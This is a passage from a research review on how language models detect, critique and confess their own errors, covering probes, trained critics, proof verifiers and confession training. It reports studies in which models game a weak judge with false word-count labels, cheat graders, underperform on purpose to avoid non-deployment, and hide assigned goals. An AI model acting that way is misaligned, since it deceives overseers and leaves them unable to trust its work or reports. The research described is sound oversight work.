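Where the work appears explains only part of the remaining conflict. Models tended to be lenient when the work appeared in their own reply, and the high false-alarm rates in code review came from programs presented in a user message. But in the early experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 abandoned many of its own correct answers when follow-up prompts asked it to find problems with them. The wording of those prompts may have outweighed any leniency due to position. Gemini's false alarms on its own olympiad answers also show that a model doesn't always favour its own work.

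Newer models seem less prone to both problems, at least on these tests. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error in all 57 trials that Chen, Su and colleagues ran. With the longest prompt, Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original answer key marked correct, a third of the rate in the original study. But GPT-5, also a reasoning model, still rated its own failing patches too generously, so success on planted errors evidently doesn't rule out trouble with errors the model makes itself.

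The task also affects how much a reviewer can object to. A reviewer can check a multiplication with one calculation, but a program can fail on unusual inputs that its author never considered, and it may be unclear from the requirement whether those inputs matter. In 22 of the 39 additional defects that Farrag confirmed, the program failed only at a numeric limit. Whether a reviewer who rejects such a program looks harsh or perceptive depends on whether the answer key counts the failure.

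None of these experiments varied position and wording separately on a model's own right and wrong answers and also checked the errors it named. Khullar and colleagues came closest, and their SWE-bench patches could be used for such a test. Each model would review its passing and failing patches in each of the three positions, once with an open question and once with a request to find faults. A judge would then compare every flag with the diagnosed cause of the failure.

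## What a model has to go on when it spots its own error

Telling a model to look for errors gives it no evidence that there is one. When a model reviews its answer without tools or outside feedback, the evidence has to come from the same network that produced the answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and under *greedy decoding* it always picks the most probable one. It is therefore puzzling how a model can judge its answer wrong when it has just built that answer from the tokens it rated most probable.

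Low probability explains how a model spots some of its errors. If its most probable answer had a probability of only 30%, a model that could access this number would have reason to reject the answer. But probability wouldn't help the model choose a replacement, since every other answer was less probable, or detect a wrong answer that had a probability of 95%.

### A second evaluation

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) proposes that a model evaluates its answer again once the answer is complete, and that this evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer. The idea comes from neuroscience. In a *first-order* account of confidence, one signal determines both a decision and the confidence in it. A *second-order* account adds another signal that can conflict with the decision.

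Producing an answer and checking it have been compared to recall and recognition in human memory. A person asked for the capital of Australia might say "Sydney" because it is the first city that comes to mind, then realise it is wrong on hearing it. Similarly, a model has only the question to work from when it produces an answer, but when it reads a finished answer it can check how well that answer fits the question.

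The main test of the idea used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence ratings, from "no chance" to "almost certain". A new prompt then gave Gemma the question and its answer, and Gemma replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, Gemma received its verdict and answered the question again. It used greedy decoding throughout, so a changed answer couldn't come from random sampling.

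Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. It rejected about 32% of its wrong answers (the hit rate) and 2% of its correct ones (the false-alarm rate), so about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The paper treats "yes, correct" as the positive response and reports a criterion of −1.34. With rejection as the positive response, the criterion is +1.34, meaning that Gemma rejected an answer only on strong evidence. Its $d'$ is 1.67 either way.

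The threshold wasn't always so high. In another test, Gemma had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On the pairs where "neither" was right, it rejected 66% of its wrong answers but also 45% of its correct ones, and $d'$ was only 0.53.

Gemma gave only verdicts, not critiques. Most of the trivia answers named a single fact, so rejecting one comes close to identifying the error, but this wouldn't be true of a long solution.

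There is good evidence that Gemma's verdict on an answer draws on something other than how probable the answer was. If the verdict reflected only that probability, the wrong answers Gemma rejected should have had lower probabilities than the wrong answers it accepted. But the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance, while Gemma's stated confidence reached 0.70.

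The final answers are weaker evidence. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt, but this may be partly because the second attempts often included reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers were right.

### What probes find

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each token and each layer of its network. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice is

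$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one token and layer. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using examples with known outcomes. If the probe then predicts the outcome on new examples, the activations contain information about it.

An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), used probes to predict whether models' answers were right. The choice of token made a large difference. For trivia answers by a version of Mistral-7B, a probe on the last token of the response scored an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the token that carried the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, scored 0.85. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.66. The probes didn't transfer well to tasks that needed different skills, so they probably weren't detecting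 a general marker of truth.

Kumaran and colleagues placed their probe on the line break immediately after the answer in the verification prompt. Activations in these models depend only on the current token and those before it, so the activations at the line break reflect the question and the answer but not the request to verify, which comes later.

The probe used these activations to predict which of Gemma's wrong answers the model was about to reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. Stated confidence and token probability together reached 0.715. One of the paper's figures gives the probe 0.892 in what appears to be the same comparison, which is still well above 0.715. A probe on an early word of the question did no better than the confidence and probability scores, so the information seems to arise after the answer.

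The probe Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma's activations learned to predict Gemma's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer was right. Its score correlated much more strongly with the strength of that verdict (0.91) than with correctness (0.46). When Gemma accepted a wrong answer, the probe had usually predicted that it would. Reading the activations with this probe would therefore show in advance which errors Gemma was going to reject, but not necessarily the two-thirds it was going to miss. The comparison supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that Gemma's activations contain more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does.

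Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers would be right. A second probe predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61, and a similar probe on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.68. At 0.61, the probe would still rank a failed correction above a successful one in about four in ten pairs, so a developer couldn't rely on it to decide when to let the model revise.

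These probes seem to detect more than how hard a question is. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. The activations after the answer improved the predictions even when the researchers accounted for this estimate.

### What interventions add

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether Gemma uses the information at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues changed its activations and observed the effect on its verdicts.

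They first replaced the answer in the verification prompt with an average of other answers' tokens, so the prompt no longer contained the answer Gemma was meant to judge. On this sample of 1,000 questions, Gemma's $d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time, leaving everything else as it was. Restoring the activations at the line break at layer 30 of 62 raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop. Restoring those at the last token of the answer, at an earlier layer, recovered all of it.

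Probes could also predict the verdict from the activations at two later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect. Gemma evidently didn't use the information about the verdict at these positions.

When the researchers erased the information at the line break alone, $d'$ hardly changed. At layer 27, erasing it at the last answer token left a $d'$ of 0.82, and erasing it at both positions left 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so the line break is enough to support error detection but isn't essential to it.

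The activations at the line break may include a copy of the answer as well as an evaluation of it. If so, restoring them might simply have let later layers evaluate the answer.

### Recovering from an error without flagging it

Gemma had to answer without reasoning. Reasoning models write out their working first, and they can reach the right answer even when the working is wrong and they haven't flagged an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the source of the "3+4=6" example, measured how often this happens. GPT-5 wrote the start of a solution to each problem, ending with an arithmetic mistake. The researchers inserted this text into another model's reasoning and let that model continue.

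Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of school maths problems. In another 55% to 78%, depending on the model, their reasoning reached a wrong result but their final answer was right. Qwen3-4B openly corrected its reasoning in 43% of problems and gave the right final answer without correcting its reasoning in another 20%. An overseer who counted only written corrections would conclude that the R1 models almost never dealt with these errors, while one who counted only final answers would conclude that they usually did.

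The paper attributes the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the models did the sum again. In the printed examples, the final answer shows the whole calculation again, with 3 + 4 = 7, and never mentions the earlier 6.

The researchers tried to rule this out by showing the model only the faulty reasoning, without the question. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of the school maths problems. But in the example given, the faulty reasoning still mentions the three eggs for breakfast and the four for muffins, which is all the model needs to redo the sum. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the R1 models recovered about as often, or more often, on newly written problems.

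An intervention provides better evidence for detection. The researchers averaged the activations of models writing final answers that recovered from an inserted error, and subtracted the average for ordinary correct solutions. They then added this difference to the models' activations while the models looked for mistakes in solutions they had not written. On one benchmark, this raised the share of errors the models located by about 5 percentage points. Accuracy on correct solutions fell in a few cases, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting errors. On problems without inserted errors, the same change raised accuracy in seven of 16 comparisons, lowered it in two and made no difference in the rest.

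The models rarely recovered from their own errors. On the unaltered school maths problems, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all cases. A fairer comparison counts only the cases with wrong reasoning, and the R1 models recovered in about 7% to 11% of those, though they had recovered from most of the inserted errors. That makes sense if recovery mainly comes from recalculating. A model will correct an inserted "3+4=6" when it redoes the sum because it would never make that mistake itself, but it may well repeat a mistake it did make.

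### Whether a model is the best judge of its own errors

If a model has an internal signal about its answers, it might be better placed than any outsider to find its own errors. One of Kumaran and colleagues' tests seems to suggest otherwise, but its comparison is uneven. Gemma judged plausible wrong answers by GPT-4o, which the prompt called "the candidate's", and rejected 69% of them, but it rejected only 41% of its own wrong answers from the same set of 1,929 questions. GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many that Gemma could answer, while Gemma's covered only the questions it had got wrong.

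A fairer test has two models judge both their own answers and each other's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), using answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They trained each model to predict whether an answer was correct, using thousands of earlier answers marked right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC for two large models.

| Reviewer | Judging Qwen2.5-72B's answers | Judging Llama3-70B's answers |
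|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. It also scored higher on the exam, 83.5% against 78.3%, so knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than having written the answer.

To reduce the effect of subject knowledge, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and asked each model whether the model answering the question would get it right. Qwen predicted Qwen's success slightly better than Llama did (0.76 against 0.73), but the two predicted Llama's success about equally well (both about 0.75). The researchers also tested five smaller models without any extra training, in case training had hidden a real advantage in judging one's own answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, and Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers worse than any other model's.

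Training on other models' mistakes also helped. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the marked answers of eight models was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than versions trained on the answers of one model. Apparently, much of what a reviewer needs can come from outside the model it reviews.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. In the paper's data, two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A signal that predicts one model's success therefore also predicts the other's, even if it contains nothing specific to the other model.

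Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On the full set of questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. When the researchers kept only questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

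The advantage was about 5%. This figure appears to be the share of the distance to perfect prediction that the model's own activations close:

$$\frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}{1 - A_{\text{other}}},$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. The difference in AUROC itself was small. In a version of the analysis that added a fourth model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three. Together, the two sets of numbers imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where 0.50 is chance.

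Choosing only disagreements also handicaps the outside probe, since any sign that the other model will succeed on these questions misleads it. This may exaggerate the advantage but doesn't explain it away, because the handicap exists only if the other model's activations contain information specifically about that model's own success.

In maths, a model's own activations predicted its errors no better than other models' activations did, even on problems where the models disagreed. On competition problems, the two sources did about equally well. On school problems, the other models' activations mostly gave better predictions, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of them. Maths probably differs from factual questions because a factual error depends on which facts a particular model has retained, while any capable model's activations can reflect how hard a maths problem is.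 The advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits this explanation.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Ashuach and colleagues found a small amount of private information, only on factual questions, and a reviewer's better knowledge of the subject could easily outweigh it. Their probes also predicted errors from the model's activations before it answered, and a model writing a critique may not use the same information.

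Researchers also disagree about whether models can describe their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of how they would act in specific test situations had a correlation of only 0.24 with how they did act. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their answers helped more in predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Neither result concerns errors directly, but the contrast suggests that a model might have some private information about an answer it has just given, even if it is poor at describing itself in general.

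### Errors the model makes every time

A second evaluation helps only if it can differ from the first. If a model has learned something false, its answer and its evaluation may both rest on that mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats every time. They took the model's greedy answer and 15 more generated with some randomness, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, for example, the model always said aluminium, a mistake that also appears on many websites. The right answer is magnesium. Such errors can be dangerous. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a small Llama model that repeatedly answered a medical question wrongly with tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

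Larger models made far fewer errors overall, but not far fewer self-consistent errors. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-3B made 2,303 self-consistent errors and 31,076 others, while Qwen2.5-72B made 4,824 and 11,796, so the self-consistent share rose from 7% to 29%. In the Llama family, that share rose from 5% at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 70 billion.

Tan and colleagues say the number of self-consistent errors stays stable or rises as models get larger, but on the trivia questions it peaked at 7 billion parameters for Qwen and 8 billion for Llama, then fell somewhat. Other errors fell much faster. These models are all from 2024, and current frontier models may follow a different pattern.

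Tan and colleagues also compared four ways of detecting the two types of error. They tested each type separately, with the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers in each test. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
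| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Comparing repeated answers fails by definition, because the researchers selected these errors for being the same every time. The result for asking the model is more informative, since that method is the closest of the four to self-critique. It did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, and for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions it was barely better than chance, at 0.53. Presenting the answer under another message role probably wouldn't help much either, since that doesn't supply the missing fact.

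The probes did better and still separated self-consistent errors from correct answers fairly well. However, they had learned from an answer key, and their scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. Some of these errors may therefore not simply be false beliefs. Orgad and colleagues likewise found cases where a model's activations indicated the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.

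An overseer can't take a model's consistent agreement with itself as reassurance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models whose answers agreed more with their own later evaluations also tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

Different models usually make different self-consistent errors. Five other models each repeated only 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on the trivia questions, and 13% to 29% on the science questions. Tan and colleagues improved detection for every model they tested by adding a probe on a second model's activations, which is one reason to consider a second reviewer. But two models that share a misconception may both accept the same wrong answer.

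## Training a model to report only errors that exist

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write critiques. The model writes many critiques, each one gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds more likely. The easiest reward to compute depends only on the verdict. A critique gets 1 if it correctly accepts or rejects the answer, and 0 otherwise.

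A critic can earn this full reward even if it invents its reasons, as critique D would for reviewing the school-trip answer. Finding the real errors in that answer requires checking 12 steps, whereas rejecting an answer because it looks doubtful takes hardly any work. Training on verdicts therefore favours careful checking only to the extent that it improves the verdicts.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains models to judge whether an image matches a written prompt, describes the same weakness. It addresses this by having the model draw a box around each fault, because a simple rule can score a box. Most flags in a proof or a program, however, are written claims that a person or another model has to check.

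### Rewarding the verdict alone

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how rewarding a critic only for its verdict affects the reasons it gives. They trained models to compare two answers that other models had written to the same request, list reasons and pick the better answer. Human experts had already picked the better answer and explained why. A model split each expert's explanation into separate points and counted how many the critic's reasons matched, with each reason matching at most one point.

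In one case, a user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer the experts preferred. o3 identified that the losing answer broke the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none of them and credited the winning answer for a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, but it did not count the characters in either answer.

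The table shows how training changed the share of expert points that the critic matched.

| Reward in training | General tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Both training runs earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer watching only the verdicts would not have seen the reasons get worse. With the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Vague flags, such as a remark that the code had a logical error, also became more common.

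The better reward multiplied a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a critic had to do well on both to earn a high reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Their score for reasons does not always penalise invented flags. It is an average precision, so it is higher when the matching reasons come first. If the experts made two points and the critic's first two reasons match them, the critic gets a perfect score however many unmatched reasons follow. Putting one unmatched reason first would lower the score to 0.58. Training also set no limit on the length of the critic's list. Because the score compares the critic's reasons with what the experts wrote, identifying a real fault that the experts overlooked adds nothing to it. On creative writing, the combined reward improved the critic's result by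 only 1.4 percentage points.

Rewarding a verifier for its reasons can also improve its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained a proof verifier this way, and it rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one trained with a verdict-only reward. Both accepted valid proofs at about the same rate.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

In an early attempt to train critics on known errors, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The two models started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), but CriticGPT was a separate reviewer, so this was not self-critique.

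Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They tried to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and a reward model learned to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

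The inserted bugs gave the contractors, who agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug, something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. But each critique was rewarded as a whole, so one that caught the inserted bug could score well even if it also made a false claim. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims in a critique, which suggests that some reports of nonexistent bugs could have gone unpenalized.

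Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

The researchers found a persistent trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but they were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. Models that invented more bugs caught more real ones as well. To adjust the balance without retraining, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

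$$\text{reward model's score} + \text{bonus} \times \text{number of passages flagged}.$$

A larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques but also more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best, because that would have required training a new assistant on the reviews from each setting.

Pairing CriticGPT with a person improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false or trivial criticism. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were about as comprehensive and contained fewer of both. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so much of their contribution was removing unjustified comments.

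CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged, and the critique may have swayed the second contractor. For roughly three in four flagged answers, the second contractor did not find a serious problem.

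McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their model still reported nonexistent bugs at a high rate, that the programs were short, and that inserted bugs differ from models' own mistakes.

### Checking the critic's claims automatically

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) automated the removal of false error reports and built it into the reward. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and assesses them. They trained it in several stages, starting with a verifier that reviewed another model's proofs.

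The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof. They had a model write proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier learned to list the issues in a proof and then predict the expert's score. If the expert gave a score of $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was

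$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that it used the required format.

For a proof that deserved 0, a verifier that predicted 0 earned full marks whatever faults it listed. Shao and colleagues describe this as a critical vulnerability. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, asking whether each issue existed and whether the issues justified the predicted score. From these grades they trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads a proof and an analysis of it and grades the analysis from 0 to 1. The verifier's new reward was

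$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the terms multiply, a correct score backed entirely by invented issues now earned nothing.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of its predicted scores stayed the same.

However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement. Training a model on any grader's scores should raise those scores, whether the model gets more accurate at flagging errors or only better at writing flags that the grader scores highly. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by blindly grading analyses from before and after this change.

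### A reward for assessing one's own proof

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could use outside criticism, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

They then trained the generator to write a proof $Y$ followed by an assessment $Z$ of that proof. The verifier scored the proof, and meta-verification graded the assessment. The reward was

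$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76 \cdot R_Y + 0.24 \cdot R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's. The table shows the main cases, assuming the format is valid.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
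| 0 | Scores it 0 and names the real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores it 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 but invents the faults | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and names the real faults | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1 | Scores it 1 and justifies the score | 1 |
| 1 | Scores it 0.5 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

In the last case, the proof contributes 0.76. The generator scores it half a point too low, so $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0.5 and the assessment adds at most 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. It should add less than that, because the meta-verifier shouldn't give full marks to an assessment that marks down a perfect proof.

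If its proof is worthless, the generator can earn a reward only by describing the faults accurately. But the proof counts for more than the assessment. A perfect proof with a useless assessment earns 0.76, over three times as much as a worthless proof with a perfect assessment. The generator does best by finding and fixing the faults in a draft before it replies, as the prompt instructs. The prompt also allows it to report issues it couldn't resolve.

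The reward favours claiming the most likely score over expressing doubt. Suppose a generator has finished a proof, and the verifier will give it 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier gives full marks whenever the generator's score is right, claiming a score of 1 earns an average of $0.24p$, and claiming 0 earns $0.24(1-p)$. A compromise score of 0.5 earns at most 0.12, which never beats the better of the other two. A generator whose proof has a 60% chance of receiving a 1 should therefore claim a 1. The reward encourages accurate verdicts and reasons, but it doesn't train the generator to report the 40% chance of error.

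A more serious limitation is that the verifier's score stands in for the truth. Suppose the verifier gives full marks to a proof with a subtle gap. A generator that also gives the proof full marks would earn 1, while one that reports the gap and scores the proof 0.5 would earn at most 0.88. Training would then discourage the generator from reporting a real error. The generator and verifier probably also share some blind spots and consistent false beliefs, because the generator starts as a copy of the trained verifier.

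### What the expert checks add

Several of the other results also came from DeepSeek's own verifier. Shao and colleagues had the generator attempt 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 32 times each. In each attempt, it could revise its proof up to seven times based on its own assessments. The average proof improved with more revisions. The proofs the generator scored highest were also clearly better than average, so its self-assessments did help pick out good proofs. But the final verifier judged which proofs were better, and the generator had been trained to agree with verifiers of this kind.

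Experts checked the system at two points, the first being when it labelled new training data. As proofs became harder to grade, the researchers generated several analyses of each one and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported an issue. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed, the proof received that score. If no reported issue held up, it received a score of 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they describe these checks only briefly.

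The second check used competition problems. For each problem, the final generator produced 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. This was self-critique, since the same model wrote and reviewed the proofs. Experts then marked its highest-scoring proofs. It solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

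This partly answers the objection about measurement. The experts confirmed that most of the proofs the model had selected through its own reviews were correct. Shao and colleagues also report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and that when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real issues in its proof.

However, "typically" describes only a few failures, since most of the problems were solved. The experts also marked proofs that had survived a very large search, so their marks don't measure the precision of the flags in one ordinary self-assessment. The marks aren't direct evidence about the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 either, because that rise concerns the verifier's analyses of another model's proofs.

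### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

DeepSeek's reward combines the quality of the work with the quality of the report. OpenAI has tried rewarding the two separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to answer a request and then write a separate report, called a *confession*. The confession lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward it got by cheating and can get a second reward for admitting it.

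Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. They accept that a model that can fool the grader of its answer might also fool the judge of its confession. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more on average by cheating. A lie in its confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can support an honest confession by showing how it cheated, and if the judge accepts such confessions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more.

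The judge can therefore have weaknesses, as long as it accepts true confessions more often than false ones. Barak and colleagues expect it to do so because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The more blatant and intentional the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to produce convincing evidence of it.

They tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks asked for text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting wrong word counts in the answers. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. Confessions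 were also highly accurate when the answer had the correct word counts, so the model wasn't just confessing to everything.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on several kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference. Even the untrained model usually said it had behaved well or didn't mention the matter. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to name a specific objective it had failed to meet as a result, and less likely to say it was unsure. The increase in correct confessions, with little change in false ones, suggests that training improved the reports and didn't just make the model more willing to confess.

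In one test, however, the model gave full confessions less often after training. In this test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Most of the incomplete confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

Models confessed less reliably when they had broken a requirement out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. A model that misunderstood the task may have no information about its error to report, unlike one that cheated. This limits what confessions can do for self-critique, because slips like the wrong multiplication in the school-trip answer are honest mistakes, and training a model to be honest won't by itself reveal errors it hasn't detected.

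The judge works without an answer key, so OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary training tasks on a large scale. But without a list of the real errors, the judge may miss those that the confession leaves out. Barak and colleagues warn that the fixed format may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Fine-tuning on admitted mistakes

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of admitting errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote 385 high-school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, which gave them 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answered a question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied truthfully. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's replies, so it learned to make some mistakes on purpose as well as to admit them.

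The researchers then tested the model on four long tasks of a very different kind. The instructions for each gave it a hidden goal to keep secret, such as sending the user a suspicious link. When an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained model reliably admitted it, with an average F1 score of 0.98, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden goal. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

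These scores measure willingness to disclose, not skill at finding errors. The hidden goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model didn't need to search for it. The correct response was to admit having the goal, even if the model had failed to carry it out.

The training may also have made the model less obedient. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 followed the developer in 72% of cases before training and 61% after. Confessing in this experiment meant disobeying an instruction to keep quiet, so some of the confessions may reflect lower obedience instead of greater honesty, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

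Two further experiments tested which examples the training needs. In the first, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, so it never learned to produce those answers itself. After this training, the model disclosed no details of its hidden goals, and it admitted having a goal much less often on two of the four tasks. In the second, the researchers also instructed the model to give a false answer, which made the errors more like its own, and part of the effect returned. Training a model to admit its own errors therefore seems to matter, though here the model had learned to make those errors deliberately.

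The second experiment separated what was true from what the model apparently believed. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its apparent belief, and another to call them true, which was wrong but matched that belief. The version trained to contradict its apparent belief showed little of the broader honesty, while the other showed much more, though less than the original training had produced.

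In this experiment, the examples that best encouraged honest disclosure taught the model to stand by its wrong answers, while accurate corrections of errors it couldn't recognise had little effect on its honesty elsewhere. This complicates training self-critiques to match the ground truth, and honest reporting and error detection may need separate training.

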